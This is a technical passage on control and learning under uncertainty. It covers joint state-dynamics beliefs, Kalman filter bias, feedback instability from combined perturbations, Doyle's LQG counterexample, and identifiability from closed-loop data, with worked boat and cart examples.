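The belief about the success rate is still 50:50, because the observation was equally likely under both rates. But state and dynamics are no longer independent. If the agent learned that it was in square 1, it would give the lower rate a probability of 5 in 6.

Suppose the agent moves east again and this time reaches the goal. The chance of this was 45% with the higher success rate and 25% with the lower one, so the probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to 64%. If the agent had stored only the totals in the table, as two separate beliefs, to save memory, it would calculate a 35% chance of reaching the goal with either rate, and its belief about the success rate would stay at 50:50.

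### The Bayes-adaptive POMDP

The corridor has only two candidate success rates, but in general every transition probability and sensor error rate may be unknown. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) extended the joint belief to this case.

An agent that sees its state can learn transition probabilities by counting. If an action has led from square 1 to square 2 in eight of ten attempts, the estimate is 0.8. The agent also starts with imaginary counts to represent what it already knows. When the state is hidden, the agent cannot tell which count to increase. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau therefore made the counts part of the hidden state. Each hypothesis in the belief consists of a state s, a set of transition counts φ and a set of observation counts ψ. At each step, the agent extends every hypothesis with every possible next state, increases the matching counts and weights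 the result by the probability of the new observation.

They tested the method on a standard problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can listen, for a small penalty, or open a door. Its hearing is right 85% of the time, but it starts with counts of five correct and three incorrect sounds for each door, which imply an accuracy of 62.5%. Suppose it first hears the tiger on the left. If the tiger is on the left, the sound was correct, and the estimated accuracy for the left side rises to 6 in 9, or 67%. If the tiger is on the right, the sound was wrong, and the estimate for the right side falls to 5 in 9, or 56%. The agent keeps both hypotheses, with weights of 5 in 8 and 3 in 8, until further sounds help it decide between them.

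Over 100 episodes, the agent's return and its model of its hearing both improved. The agent knew the transition probabilities and was uncertain about its sensor, but the update treats transition and observation counts the same way.

The construction turns a POMDP with an unknown model into a larger POMDP with a known one. In principle, the best policy for the larger problem also best balances learning the model, identifying the state and collecting reward. However, the number of hypotheses grows rapidly and can reach |S|ᵗ⁺¹ after t steps, or about four million after ten steps in a world with four states. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) explain in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* that the number grows this way because every sequence of states that the agent might have passed through must be considered.

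Approximations can greatly reduce the burden. In the tiger problem, keeping only the two most probable hypotheses after each update gave good performance, whereas random sampling needed 64 to improve on the initial model. Two hypotheses might not be enough for a robot with many possible faults. *BADDr* (2022) generalizes the framework beyond counts and represents the belief as weighted pairs, each containing a state and a set of dynamics parameters.

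An agent with a joint belief can only identify faults to which that belief gives some probability. Ross and colleagues note that the belief should converge on the true parameters if the initial belief gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them. If the drifting robot gave no probability to a loose wheel, it would have to attribute the drift to something else, such as an error in its position. The simulated walker had no explicit belief of this kind and was not trained with perturbations, so its failure does not show that an agent prepared for them would also have failed.

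### A two-bit example

In the corridor, the dependence between state and dynamics was weak. In a simpler example, it is complete. A cart on a track faces either east (0) or west (1), and its motor wiring is either normal (0) or reversed (1). Each bit is set by an independent fair coin flip. The agent commands the cart to drive forward and observes only which way it moves. The cart moves east if the bits are equal and west if they differ. Suppose it moves east.

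| Facing and wiring | Before the move | After the move | From two separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, normal | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| East, reversed | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| West, normal | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| West, reversed | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. After the move, the direction the cart faces is still a fair coin, and so is its wiring. But only two of the four combinations remain possible, so the entropy of the pair has fallen from 2 bits to 1. Mutual information measures the dependence between the two:

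I(s; θ) = H(s) + H(θ) − H(s, θ).

The mutual information was 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits before the move and is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit afterwards. If the agent now learns either fact, it also knows the other. In the corridor, the mutual information was only about 0.15 bits after the first move.

Mutual information is also the amount of information the agent loses if it replaces the joint belief with two separate ones. In the cart example, the agent loses everything it has learned. It knew from the joint belief that another forward command would move the cart east again, but with separate beliefs it considers east and west equally likely.

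Banerjee and Goan call this kind of dependence epistemic coupling and base κ, their proposed warning signal, on it. The total entropy is the sum of the two uncertainties minus their mutual information, so coupling makes the total smaller than the sum. Their claim that the two uncertainties "do not simply add, they multiply" is therefore wrong in terms of entropy. High mutual information isn't bad in itself, because it means that one well-chosen measurement can reduce uncertainty about both the state and the dynamics. Low mutual information doesn't guarantee safety either. For example, it was zero before the cart moved, when the agent knew least. Coupling can still contribute to an excess loss if the agent ignores it, or if the combinations of state and dynamics that remain possible require different actions.

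### When ambiguity does no harm

Some ambiguity about state and dynamics remains however much data the agent collects. Consider a linear system with state x, input u and output y:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, yₖ = Cxₖ.

Changing the state's coordinates to x̃ = Sx, where S is any invertible matrix, turns the matrices A, B and C into SAS⁻¹, SB and CS⁻¹, but every input still produces the same output. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) concludes that the "true" matrices cannot be identified if nothing else is known about the system. *Quantum Hamiltonian Identifiability via a Similarity Transformation Approach and Beyond* (2018) cites Kalman's converse result that if two such models have the same input-output behaviour, and each is as small as possible, they differ only by a change of coordinates.

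This ambiguity is harmless if the agent's task concerns only the outputs. Suppose x is a vehicle's speed and y is its speedometer reading. A half-strength motor with a speedometer that shows double the true speed produces the same readings as a full-strength motor with an accurate speedometer. An agent that has to keep the reading at 2 metres per second can use the same commands in both cases. The ambiguity matters if the agent has to keep the actual speed at 2 metres per second, because a reading of 2 could mean a speed of 2 or 1. Prior knowledge can remove the ambiguity. For example, if the agent knows that the speedometer is accurate, it can also determine the motor's strength from the readings.

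Other ambiguities do not affect stability. *Fast identification and stabilization of unknown linear systems* (2022) considers models that are the same for the part of the state that the inputs can influence but differ for the rest. The same feedback rules stabilize all of these models, provided they can be stabilized at all, so designing a stabilizing controller does not require identifying the correct model.

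Whether the ambiguity about the cart matters depends on the task. If the agent only has to move the cart east, the forward command is right for both remaining combinations. If the cart must reach a charger front end first, the agent has to know which way the cart faces, and a guess will be wrong half the time. The drifting robot poses a similar problem because the two explanations of its drift call for different responses. In both examples, the agent can act without resolving the ambiguity if one course of action is best under every explanation that is still plausible. Otherwise, it may be able to try other actions that produce observations distinguishing the explanations.

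### Ljung's analysis of the extended Kalman filter

Exact joint beliefs are rarely practical for continuous systems, so engineers have long approximated them with the extended Kalman filter. It treats the unknown parameters as additional state variables and estimates everything together. This makes the problem nonlinear even if the original system is linear, because the prediction multiplies one unknown, A(θ), by another, x. The filter therefore replaces the dynamics at each step with a linear approximation around its current estimates.

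Banerjee and Goan point out that such a filter merges distinct hypotheses into one average. The cart is an extreme case. If +1 stands for facing east or normal wiring, and −1 for facing west or reversed wiring, the direction of movement is the product of the heading and wiring values. After the first move, the average of each value is 0, so a filter centred on the averages predicts no movement. The slope of the product is also zero at that point, so the filter's gain is zero and it learns nothing from any later movement. An exact joint belief could still be updated correctly from the same data.

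Less extreme cases can go wrong as well. Ljung (1979), in *Asymptotic behavior of the extended Kalman filter as a parameter estimator*, showed that for linear systems with unknown parameters the estimates may be biased or may diverge. Linden and colleagues give the equations. At each step the filter calculates the prediction error e, the difference between the actual and the predicted reading, and uses it to correct both estimates:

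x̂ₖ₊₁ = A(θ̂)x̂ₖ + B(θ̂)uₖ + Keₖ, θ̂ₖ₊₁ = θ̂ₖ + Leₖ.

The gains K and L determine how much of the error the filter attributes to the state and how much to the parameters.

Ljung interpreted the parameter update as an attempt to minimize V(θ), the average squared prediction error of a filter that uses a constant θ. To move downhill on V, the filter has to know how its predictions depend on θ. For a single state with xₖ₊₁ = θxₖ plus noise, and a sensor that measures x directly, the sensitivity w of the prediction to θ follows

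wₖ₊₁ = (θ − K)wₖ + x̂ₖ + (dK/dθ)eₖ.

The last term appears because the best gain depends on θ. In El Kolei's example, the best gain for correcting the current estimate is 0.45 if the fraction is 0.7 and 0.49 if it is 0.85. The standard extended Kalman filter leaves this term out, so its steps may not reduce the objective, and the estimate can converge to the wrong value or fail to converge.

Ljung's correction restores the missing term. It also requires a safeguard that keeps θ̂ within the range where the filter is stable, because the prediction errors can grow without limit outside that range. With both changes, the estimates converge. Schnekenburger (1988) explains in *A modified extended kalman filter as a parameter estimator* that they may converge to a local minimum of V, which is not necessarily the lowest overall, although Ljung calls the results global.

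The corrected filter also finds the θ that predicts best under its own assumptions about noise, which need not be the true θ. Linden and colleagues' learning filter included the missing term, but its estimates were still biased when the input records were noisy. The correction was also awkward to use. Schnekenburger had to solve three coupled matrix equations for each parameter at every time step, using eleven iterations each time. Keeping the filter stable required setting the initial parameter uncertainty unrealistically low, and the estimates then did not converge without further adjustments.

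In *Identification of a Kalman Filter*, Simpson and Diehl (2026) studied the case where the matrices A, B and C are known and only the filter's gain has to be learned from data. With little data, the prediction error can have several local minima, and an algorithm may stop at the wrong one. They proved that these false minima disappear as the amount of data grows, so any local solution within the allowed range converges to the true gain. In a simulation with two states, 50 random starting points all led to the same solution. The result does not extend to every case where the dynamics are also unknown, because a poor choice of parameters can always create false minima.

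These results show that joint estimation is difficult but often possible. However, their guarantees apply to long records from a system that does not change. In one of Simpson and Diehl's simulations, each halving of the error took about four times as many readings. The simulated walker receives 125 readings per second, can fall within a second or two, and must keep acting on its estimates in the meantime.

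## How feedback turns two tolerable errors into instability

A controller's actions change the state it measures next, so an error at one step can carry over to the next, either smaller or larger. Two perturbations can together make errors grow even when errors would still shrink under either one alone. This can happen even in a system with one variable and a fixed rule for choosing actions, where the agent does no estimation or learning.

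### A boat with a strong thruster and a late sensor

Suppose a boat has to stay at a mark while waves push it about. Let x be its distance from the mark, u the command to its thruster and b the strength of the thruster:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t).

The pushes w are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller follows the rule u(t) = −0.9x(t), so with the normal strength b = 1, each command cancels 90% of the displacement. Substituting the rule gives

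x(t+1) = (1 − 0.9b)·x(t) + w(t).

Engineers call the factor 1 − 0.9b the pole. It is the fraction of a displacement that remains one step later. In the long run the variance V of the position satisfies V = (1 − 0.9b)²V + 1, so

V = 1 / (1 − (1 − 0.9b)²).

With b = 1, the pole is 0.1 and the variance is 1.01. If the thruster is 80% too strong (b = 1.8), the pole is −0.62, so the boat overshoots the mark with every correction, but the variance is only 1.62.

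Next, suppose the thruster is normal but each position reading arrives one step late, so that u(t) = −0.9x(t−1). Writing g for 0.9b, the motion becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−1) + w(t).

Let C be the average of x(t)·x(t−1). Multiplying the equation by x(t) and averaging gives C = V − gC, so C = V/(1 + g). Squaring the equation and averaging gives V = V + g²V − 2gC + 1. Together these yield

V = (1 + g) / (g(1 − g)(2 + g)).

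For b = 1, this is 1.9/0.261, or 7.28. The late reading does more harm than the other perturbation, but the boat still stays near the mark.

If variance serves as the measure of loss, the strong thruster adds 0.61 to the normal 1.01 and the late reading adds 6.27. The additive prediction for the combined condition is therefore a variance of 7.89. In fact there is no long-run variance at all. Leaving out the waves and trying a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ gives

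z² − z + g = 0,

and the two roots are the poles of the delayed system. With b = 1.8, g is 1.62 and the roots are a complex pair. Their product is 1.62, so each has size √1.62, or 1.27. The boat swings from side to side, and its swings grow by 27% per step, or about elevenfold in ten steps.

### Where the stability limits lie

Without a lag, displacements die out if the pole lies between −1 and 1, which means 0 < b < 2.22. With a one-step lag, there are two poles, whose sum is 1 and whose product is g. If 0 < g ≤ 1/4, both poles are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the system is stable. If g > 1/4, they are a complex pair of magnitude √g, so the system is stable only if g < 1, which means b < 1.11. The lag therefore halves the maximum thruster strength at which the system is stable. At a strength of 1.8, the system is stable without the lag but unstable with it.

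Longer lags lower the limit further. With a lag of d steps, the poles satisfy zᵈ(z − 1) = −g. At the limit, a pole has size exactly 1 and can be written as e^(iω). Matching the angles on both sides gives ω = π/(2d + 1), and matching the lengths gives

g = 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)).

The limit on g is 2 with no lag, 1 with one step of lag and 0.62 with two. The normal thruster has a g of 0.9, so it can tolerate one step of lag but not two.

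A stability margin measures how far a system is from becoming unstable. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) uses two common kinds. The upper gain margin is the largest factor by which the system's response can grow before it becomes unstable, and the delay margin is the longest measurement delay it tolerates. The boat has a gain margin of 2.22 and a delay margin of one step. The strong thruster and the late reading are each within the relevant margin, but together they make the system unstable.

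Aviation regulators often set requirements for the gain margin and the phase margin, which measures how far the timing of an oscillation can shift before the system becomes unstable. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) warns that a system with large margins of both kinds can still become unstable when gain and phase change together, even by an arbitrarily small amount. The paper therefore trains controllers to meet a disk margin, which allows for simultaneous changes in both.

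### A weak thruster that offsets the lag

The same boat can also produce an excess of the opposite sign. Suppose its thruster has half the normal strength, so b = 0.5 and g = 0.45.

| Thruster strength | Variance without lag | Variance with one-step lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 7.28 |
| 1.8 | 1.62 | Grows without limit |

Adding the separate effects of the weak thruster and the lag gives a predicted variance of 7.70, but the actual variance is 2.39. Each late command moves the boat less when the thruster is weak, so the boat overshoots less. Half strength is close to ideal for this rule and lag, since no other strength brings the variance below 2.38.

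Subtracting the two variance formulas shows how much the lag adds at any strength for which the boat remains stable:

2 / ((1 − g)(4 − g²)).

This increases with g, so weakening the thruster always reduces the harm from the lag, and strengthening it always increases that harm. A test would find only offsets if it only weakened the thruster, and only super-additive losses if it only strengthened it. Tests on simulated robots have also found perturbations that offset each other.

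The weak thruster is worse than the normal one without the lag but better with it. This is a crossover interaction in Loftus's sense, so rescaling cannot remove it.

### The separation principle

The boat's rule is crude because it ignores the command already on its way. An agent that knows about the lag can add the effect of its last command to the late reading,

x̂(t) = x(t−1) + u(t−1),

and then choose u(t) = −0.9x̂(t). With b = 1, this lowers the variance from 7.28 to 2.01. No controller could get below 2, because two of the pushes that determine the next position are not yet in the readings.

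Acting on an estimate as if it were the truth is called certainty equivalence. This is optimal in linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems, where the dynamics are linear, the noise is normally distributed, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared states and squared commands. The separation principle states that the optimal LQG controller combines a Kalman filter with the feedback rule that would be optimal if the state were visible, and that engineers can design the two independently.

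The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the command has a known effect, which enters both the real system and the filter's prediction and so cancels out of the difference between them. The principle depends on this cancellation, which keeps the controller's actions from affecting the size of the estimation error.

The cancellation fails if the model of the actuator is wrong. If the boat's controller assumes b = 1, its estimation error is

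x(t) − x̂(t) = (b − 1)·u(t−1) + w(t−1).

When the strength is correct, the error contains only the last push. With b = 1.8, it also contains 80% of the last command, and the next command depends on that error. The variance is then 3.99, compared with an additive prediction of 2.62. The boat remains stable because the poles, which now satisfy z² − 0.1z + 0.9(b − 1) = 0, have size 0.85. Instability begins at b = 2.11, close to the limit without any lag. Separation therefore fails here without making the boat unstable, and the excess loss is much smaller than under the crude rule.

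*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the general form. Let B be the effect of commands in the model and B⋆ their true effect. K is the feedback gain, L is the filter gain, and A and C describe the dynamics and the sensor. Leaving out the noise:

new estimate = (A − BK)·estimate + LC·error

new error = (B − B⋆)K·estimate + (A − LC)·error

If B = B⋆, the error evolves independently of the estimate, and the whole system is stable as long as each part is. Otherwise the error and the estimate feed into each other, which can make the system unstable even when each part is stable on its own. In the textbook's example, two quantities keep 0.9 and 0.8 of their values at each step. The second feeds into the first with weight 1, and the first feeds into the second with weight t. With t = 0, both die out. A steady input accumulates to ten times its size in the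 first quantity and five times its size in the second, so one trip around the loop multiplies a steady signal by 50t. The system becomes unstable once this factor exceeds 1, which happens when t exceeds 0.02.

Even with a correct model, estimation and control cannot always be designed separately. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) studies systems in which the commands affect what the sensors can reveal, and shows that minimizing the usual cost can maximize the estimation error. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) considers nonlinear machines with fewer motors than directions of movement, such as walking robots. It finds that estimation and control affect each other, but that the machine remains stable as long as its errors stay within a calculable range.

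### Doyle's counterexample

An optimal controller that observes the full state of a linear system is guaranteed to tolerate any increase in actuator strength and any reduction to no less than half. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers, which act on estimates of the state, have no such guarantee.

The counterexample has two state variables that both grow if left alone:

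ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w.

The dots denote rates of change. The noise w has intensity σ and pushes both variables equally. The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller then has a feedback gain f and a filter gain d:

u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), f = 2 + √(4 + q), d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now let the true actuator be m times as strong as the model assumes. Tu (2017), in *no gain margins lqg*, works through the algebra and finds two necessary conditions for stability:

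1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0.

The first condition requires m < 1 + 1/(df). Raising q and σ makes d and f grow without limit, so the tolerated increase in m can be arbitrarily small. With d = f = 10,000, an actuator that is one part in a million too strong destabilizes the system. The second condition limits reductions in m in a similar way.

Extreme gains make the point vividly, but the margins are narrow even with moderate ones. For q = σ = 1, both gains are about 4.24. The notes *doyle counterexample* list the range of actuator strengths that each controller tolerates:

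| What the controller uses | Lowest stable strength | Highest stable strength |
|---|---|---|
| Both state variables | 0.47 | No limit |
| Kalman filter estimates | 0.92 | 1.06 |

The first row follows from the system matrix, which has determinant 1 and trace 2 − fm when both variables are visible. The system is then stable whenever m > 2/f, so an actuator that is 10% too strong would be harmless if the state were visible. Hiding x₂ would also leave the system stable if the actuator were correct, but the two errors together make it unstable.

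The filter contributes to the instability by misattributing the error. In the model, random pushes always move x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, so the filter corrects both estimates equally whenever a reading differs from its prediction. But a wrong actuator strength disturbs only x₂, so part of the correction goes to x₁ by mistake, and the next command is based on the resulting estimates.

The filter gain d increases with the ratio of random pushes to sensor noise, so a less noisy sensor raises d and narrows the range of safe actuator strengths. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the same effect in a discrete-time example, where a more precise sensor makes the optimal filter more aggressive. Greater uncertainty about the state due to sensor noise therefore does not always make a system more sensitive to changed dynamics.

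A controller can have a large gain margin even when some of the state is hidden. The *doyle counterexample* notes include a conventional PID controller for the same system, which responds to the measured output, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. It tolerates any actuator strength above 0.33, but has a higher expected cost under the model. Its delay margin is also smaller, at 0.077 time units against 0.132 for the LQG controller. The choice between the two could therefore depend on whether someone tested only actuator strength or only delays.

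### Learned policies with the same weakness

Reinforcement learning often uses no explicit model, but the problem remains. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) applied a simple learning method to a discrete-time version of Doyle's example. Their policy had a memory, four adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of the system. They started from 30,000 random parameter settings and improved each with 100 gradient steps. To save time, they calculated each policy's expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs.

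The best learned policy's cost was about 8% above the optimum. The policy was stable for actuator strengths from 0.963 to 1.011, so an actuator just over 1% too strong would destabilize it. The optimal controller was stable only from 0.980 to 1.0007, so a longer or better search would have reduced the learned policy's margin.

In their second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, they repeated the training 25 times. The costs of the resulting policies ranged from 4% to 18% above the optimum, and their disk margins ranged from 1.013 to 1.31. With a disk margin of 1.31, the actuator can be 31% too strong, but with 1.013 it can be only 1.3% too strong. Policies with similar returns under normal conditions can differ greatly in how close they are to instability, which is another reason to test several training seeds.

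Venkataraman and Seiler then multiplied the policy's commands in each training run by 1 + δ, where δ was a random number between −b and b, and tried values of b up to 0.4. Training with larger perturbations produced larger disk margins in both examples, but worse performance under normal conditions. In Doyle's example, adding more random pushes to the state made the margins smaller. Adding noise during training is therefore no substitute for varying the dynamics, because the pushes come from outside the feedback loop, while a wrong actuator strength changes the loop itself.

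Both examples are small linear systems. They show that hidden state and reward maximization are enough to produce a fragile policy, but they don't show how often training a large neural network on a walking robot produces one.

### Why small model errors usually cost little

Although optimal controllers can be fragile, acting on an estimated model is often very efficient. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied a controller that fits a model to data and treats it as the truth. They proved that if every part of the model is within ε of the correct value, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε², whether the state is visible or hidden. Halving a small model error therefore cuts the bound on the extra cost to a quarter.

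The square comes from basic calculus. The optimal controller sits at the bottom of a smooth cost curve, where the slope is zero, so a small mistake in the controller's gain changes the cost only to second order. The boat makes this concrete. Suppose it has no sensor lag, and the controller tries to cancel the whole displacement with u = −x/b̂, where b̂ is its estimate of the thruster's strength. If the true strength is (1 + r)·b̂, the pole is −r and the variance exceeds its minimum of 1 by

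r² / (1 − r²).

A 10% error adds 0.01 to the variance, a 50% error adds 0.33 and a 90% error adds 4.26. At 100% the variance is infinite. The numerator is the second-order cost that Mania and colleagues describe, and the denominator is the distance to the stability boundary, where the cost becomes unbounded, as in Doyle's example.

Their bounds have the same structure. For hidden state, the permitted model error shrinks with (1 − γ²)², where γ is slightly above the size of the largest pole, and the bound on the extra cost grows with 1/(1 − γ²)⁵. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the permitted error about 90 times smaller and the cost bound about 80,000 times larger. These are worst-case guarantees, so the actual changes may be far smaller. The bounds also worsen steeply as the feedback and filter gains grow, and in Doyle's example both gains grow without limit.

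The two results are compatible because Mania and colleagues fix a system and let the model error shrink, while Doyle shows that no single error size is safe for every system. Mania and colleagues make this comparison themselves, noting that their guarantee depends on how much mismatch a given system tolerates. In Doyle's example with q = σ = 1, an actuator error of 0.1% is small compared with the 6% margin and would reduce performance only slightly, but an error of 6% leads to instability.

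A system can have a narrow stability margin even when its state is fully visible. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose state grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step without control. The objective penalizes commands heavily, so the optimal controller uses small ones. If the controller is designed for an estimate of 1.01 instead of 1.05, it subtracts only 0.0424 of the state per step. The state then grows by a factor of 1.0076 per step, so a 4% error in the estimate leaves the system unstable.

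They compared certainty equivalence with two more cautious methods. Robust control minimizes the worst-case loss over all plausible models, and domain randomization minimizes the average loss over a sample of them. In simulations of a system with three state variables, both cautious methods needed less data than certainty equivalence to stabilize the system. With more data, domain randomization caught up with certainty equivalence, while robust control improved more slowly. Caution therefore helped most when the model error was still large relative to the margin.

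A second perturbation can change the margin as well as add to the loss. For the boat with its original rule, the sensor lag reduced the strongest tolerable thruster from 2.22 to 1.11. The losses from a stronger thruster then rise much sooner:

| Thruster strength | Variance without lag | Variance with one-step lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 7.28 |
| 1.05 | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| 1.10 | 1.00 | 67 |
| 1.11 | 1.00 | 667 |

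Without the lag, these small changes in strength have almost no effect. A second-order approximation made under normal conditions would miss the rise completely, because it describes the cost near the optimum and doesn't show where the boundary will be once the sensor lags.

### Falls as irreversible failures

The variance rises smoothly up to the boundary, but the return can drop suddenly. Suppose the boat earns one point per step, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps or as soon as the boat drifts more than 15 units from the mark. A typical displacement is 1.3 units with the strong thruster alone and 2.7 with the late sensor alone. In either case fewer than one episode in ten thousand would end early, so both losses are practically zero, and adding them predicts practically no loss for the combination. With both perturbations, however, the swings usually exceed 15 units within 10 to 20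 steps, and the boat loses about 98% or 99% of its return.

The late sensor alone raises the variance sevenfold, but the boat still earns full reward for every step because it stays within the distance limit. A test that records only the return would miss that the boat has lost most of its safety margin. Recording how far the state strays from normal would reveal this loss.

A walking robot can't recover from a brief error that makes it fall, because the fall ends the episode. The fall may become inevitable while the robot is still upright and earning reward. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes unsafe states, which already violate a constraint, from unviable actions, which lead to a violation that no later action can prevent.

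An unstable system may not fail during a test. The boat's swings double in about three steps, whereas the state in Fujinami and colleagues' example takes about 90. A short episode could end before such slow growth became visible, while a longer one might end in total failure. The measured excess loss therefore depends on episode length as well as on the perturbations.

A stability boundary could explain why Banerjee and Goan found large excess losses in only a minority of walker configurations, apparently more often with delays. Most combinations of perturbations would stay within the boundary and cause moderate or even offsetting losses, while a few would cross it and make the walker fall. The walker's steady speed under each perturbation alone, and its fall under both, fit this account but do not prove it, because the walker is nonlinear and a single severe stumble could also make it fall.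 Varying the strength of both perturbations in small increments would test this better. If a boundary is responsible, the strongest actuator change that the walker survives should shrink as the sensors get worse, and recordings should show its swings growing over several steps before it falls.

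## Why normal operation may not show which error has occurred

A controller that works well keeps its system close to the target, so its records contain little evidence about how the system behaves away from it. It also computes each action from its readings, so actions and readings do not vary independently. A robot can therefore collect thousands of readings without learning whether its sensors or its actuators have changed.

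### A boat whose thruster might be reversed

Suppose the boat has an accurate position sensor with no lag. The agent knows neither the strength b of its thruster nor the fraction a of a displacement that would remain after one step without any command:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t).

The true values are a = 1 and b = 1, and the controller follows its usual rule, u(t) = −0.9x(t). Substituting the rule gives

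x(t+1) = (a − 0.9b)·x(t) + w(t).

The positions reveal that a − 0.9b is 0.1, but nothing else about a and b. The record of commands doesn't help, because every command is just −0.9 times the position. Very different boats fit the same data equally well:

| a | b | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Normal thruster |
| 1.45 | 1.5 | Strong thruster, displacements grow by themselves |
| 0.1 | 0 | Dead thruster, displacements die out by themselves |
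| −0.8 | −1 | Reversed thruster |

The ambiguity is harmless while the rule stays the same, because all four boats then move the same way. But if the agent doubled its commands, the pole would be −0.8 for the first boat and −1.25 for the second, so the second boat would become unstable.

If the boat ran for a while with a different gain, such as 0.5, the agent could learn a − 0.5b from the data and solve the two equations for a and b. A late sensor also helps, although the lag made the boat's variance seven times as large. If u(t) = −0.9x(t−1), the command is no longer a multiple of the current position, so an agent that knows the lag can eventually determine both numbers.

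Industrial controllers have the same problem. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example with two process parameters that engineers can determine uniquely without feedback. With feedback, they may not be able to, though they still can if they know the controller's gain and if either the target or a disturbance varies enough.

Feedback can also lead to a definite wrong answer. Suppose the agent knows that a = 1, but its position sensor has random errors with variance 1. It estimates b by comparing each command with the change in the reading that follows. When a reading is too high by chance, the controller pushes the boat back harder. The next reading would tend to be lower anyway, because the chance error does not recur, but the agent attributes the whole change to the thruster. Its estimate approaches

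1 + R / (0.9(V + R)),

where R = 1 is the variance of the sensor errors and V = 1.83 is the variance of the true position. The result is 1.39, so a noisy sensor looks like a thruster that is 39% too strong. Commands chosen independently of the readings would not cause this bias. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes the general problem: feedback carries noise from the output into the input, so fitting a model directly can miss the true system even with infinite data.

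### Persistent excitation

The usual remedy is to add a probing signal d to the command, so that u(t) = −0.9x(t) + d(t). The boat then follows

x(t+1) = (a − 0.9b)·x(t) + b·d(t) + w(t),

and because d varies independently of x, the agent can estimate b separately.

A signal that varies enough for such purposes is called persistently exciting. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) gives the standard definition. Let D be the vector of the last n values of the probing signal. The signal is persistently exciting of order n if the average of the matrix DDᵀ is positive definite, meaning that no weighted sum of n successive values is always zero. A constant signal has order 1, because the difference between two successive values is always zero. A single sine wave has order 2, and a series of independent coin flips between −1 and 1 has every order. The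 paper proves that for a common class of linear models, a bounded probing signal of high enough order makes the data informative enough even if the target never moves.

Persistent excitation makes learning possible, but learning may still be slow. If the probe is random with variance s², the standard error of the estimate of b after N steps is about 1/(s√N). Reducing it to 0.1 requires Ns² = 100, which means 10,000 steps with s = 0.1 or 400 steps with s = 0.5. The probe adds about s² to the boat's variance at each step, so it adds about 100 in total squared displacement in both cases, spread over more steps when the probe is weaker.

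### The bursting cycle

An adaptive controller estimates the dynamics as it runs and adjusts its control rule to match. To follow changes in the dynamics, it usually gives old data less and less weight. During quiet operation, however, new data do not replace the evidence it discards. In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), Anderson showed that several widely known algorithms can then produce bursts, in which the system's variables suddenly grow and then settle.

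Suppose the agent controls the boat with the rule u = −(â/b̂)x, where â and b̂ are its current estimates of a and b. At first both are correct, the gain â/b̂ is 1 and the boat stays near its mark. The agent can now learn from the data only that a and b are equal, so noise can move both estimates up or down together without affecting the boat. Suppose both drift down to 0.04. An error that adds 0.05 to â would have raised the gain only to 1.05 at the start, but now raises it to 2.25. The pole becomes 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, and the boat's swings grow by 25% per step.

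These swings soon become much larger than the random pushes, so they provide clear evidence. The earlier data showed that a − b = 0, and the new data show that a − 2.25b = −1.25. Together, these equations give a = b = 1. The agent corrects its estimates and the swings die down. The next drift can then begin. An observer might mistake each burst of swings for a new fault, although neither the boat nor its sensor has changed.

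### Drift towards unmodelled dynamics

Drift is more dangerous when the real system contains dynamics that the model omits. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined algorithms with published proofs of stability. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain features of the system's structure. In the simplest algorithm, a controller parameter k changes at the rate

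dk/dt = w·e,

where e is the difference between the measured output and its target, and w is a signal derived from the system's input or output. A periodic disturbance in the measured output puts a sine wave of the same frequency into both w and e. The product of two such waves usually has a non-zero average, so k keeps drifting.

Rohrs and colleagues' main example treats a system as first-order, omitting two fast, strongly damped poles. A truly first-order system of this kind would be stable with any amount of negative feedback. With the extra poles, it becomes unstable above a feedback gain of about 17. The simulations start well below that, at 0.65. When Rohrs and colleagues held the command constant and added a small sine wave to the measured output, the output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation while the gain drifted until the system became unstable. A constant measurement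 error eventually had the same effect.

Neither error alone would destabilize this example. The measurement disturbance makes the gain drift, and the extra poles create the stability limit that the gain eventually reaches. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long.

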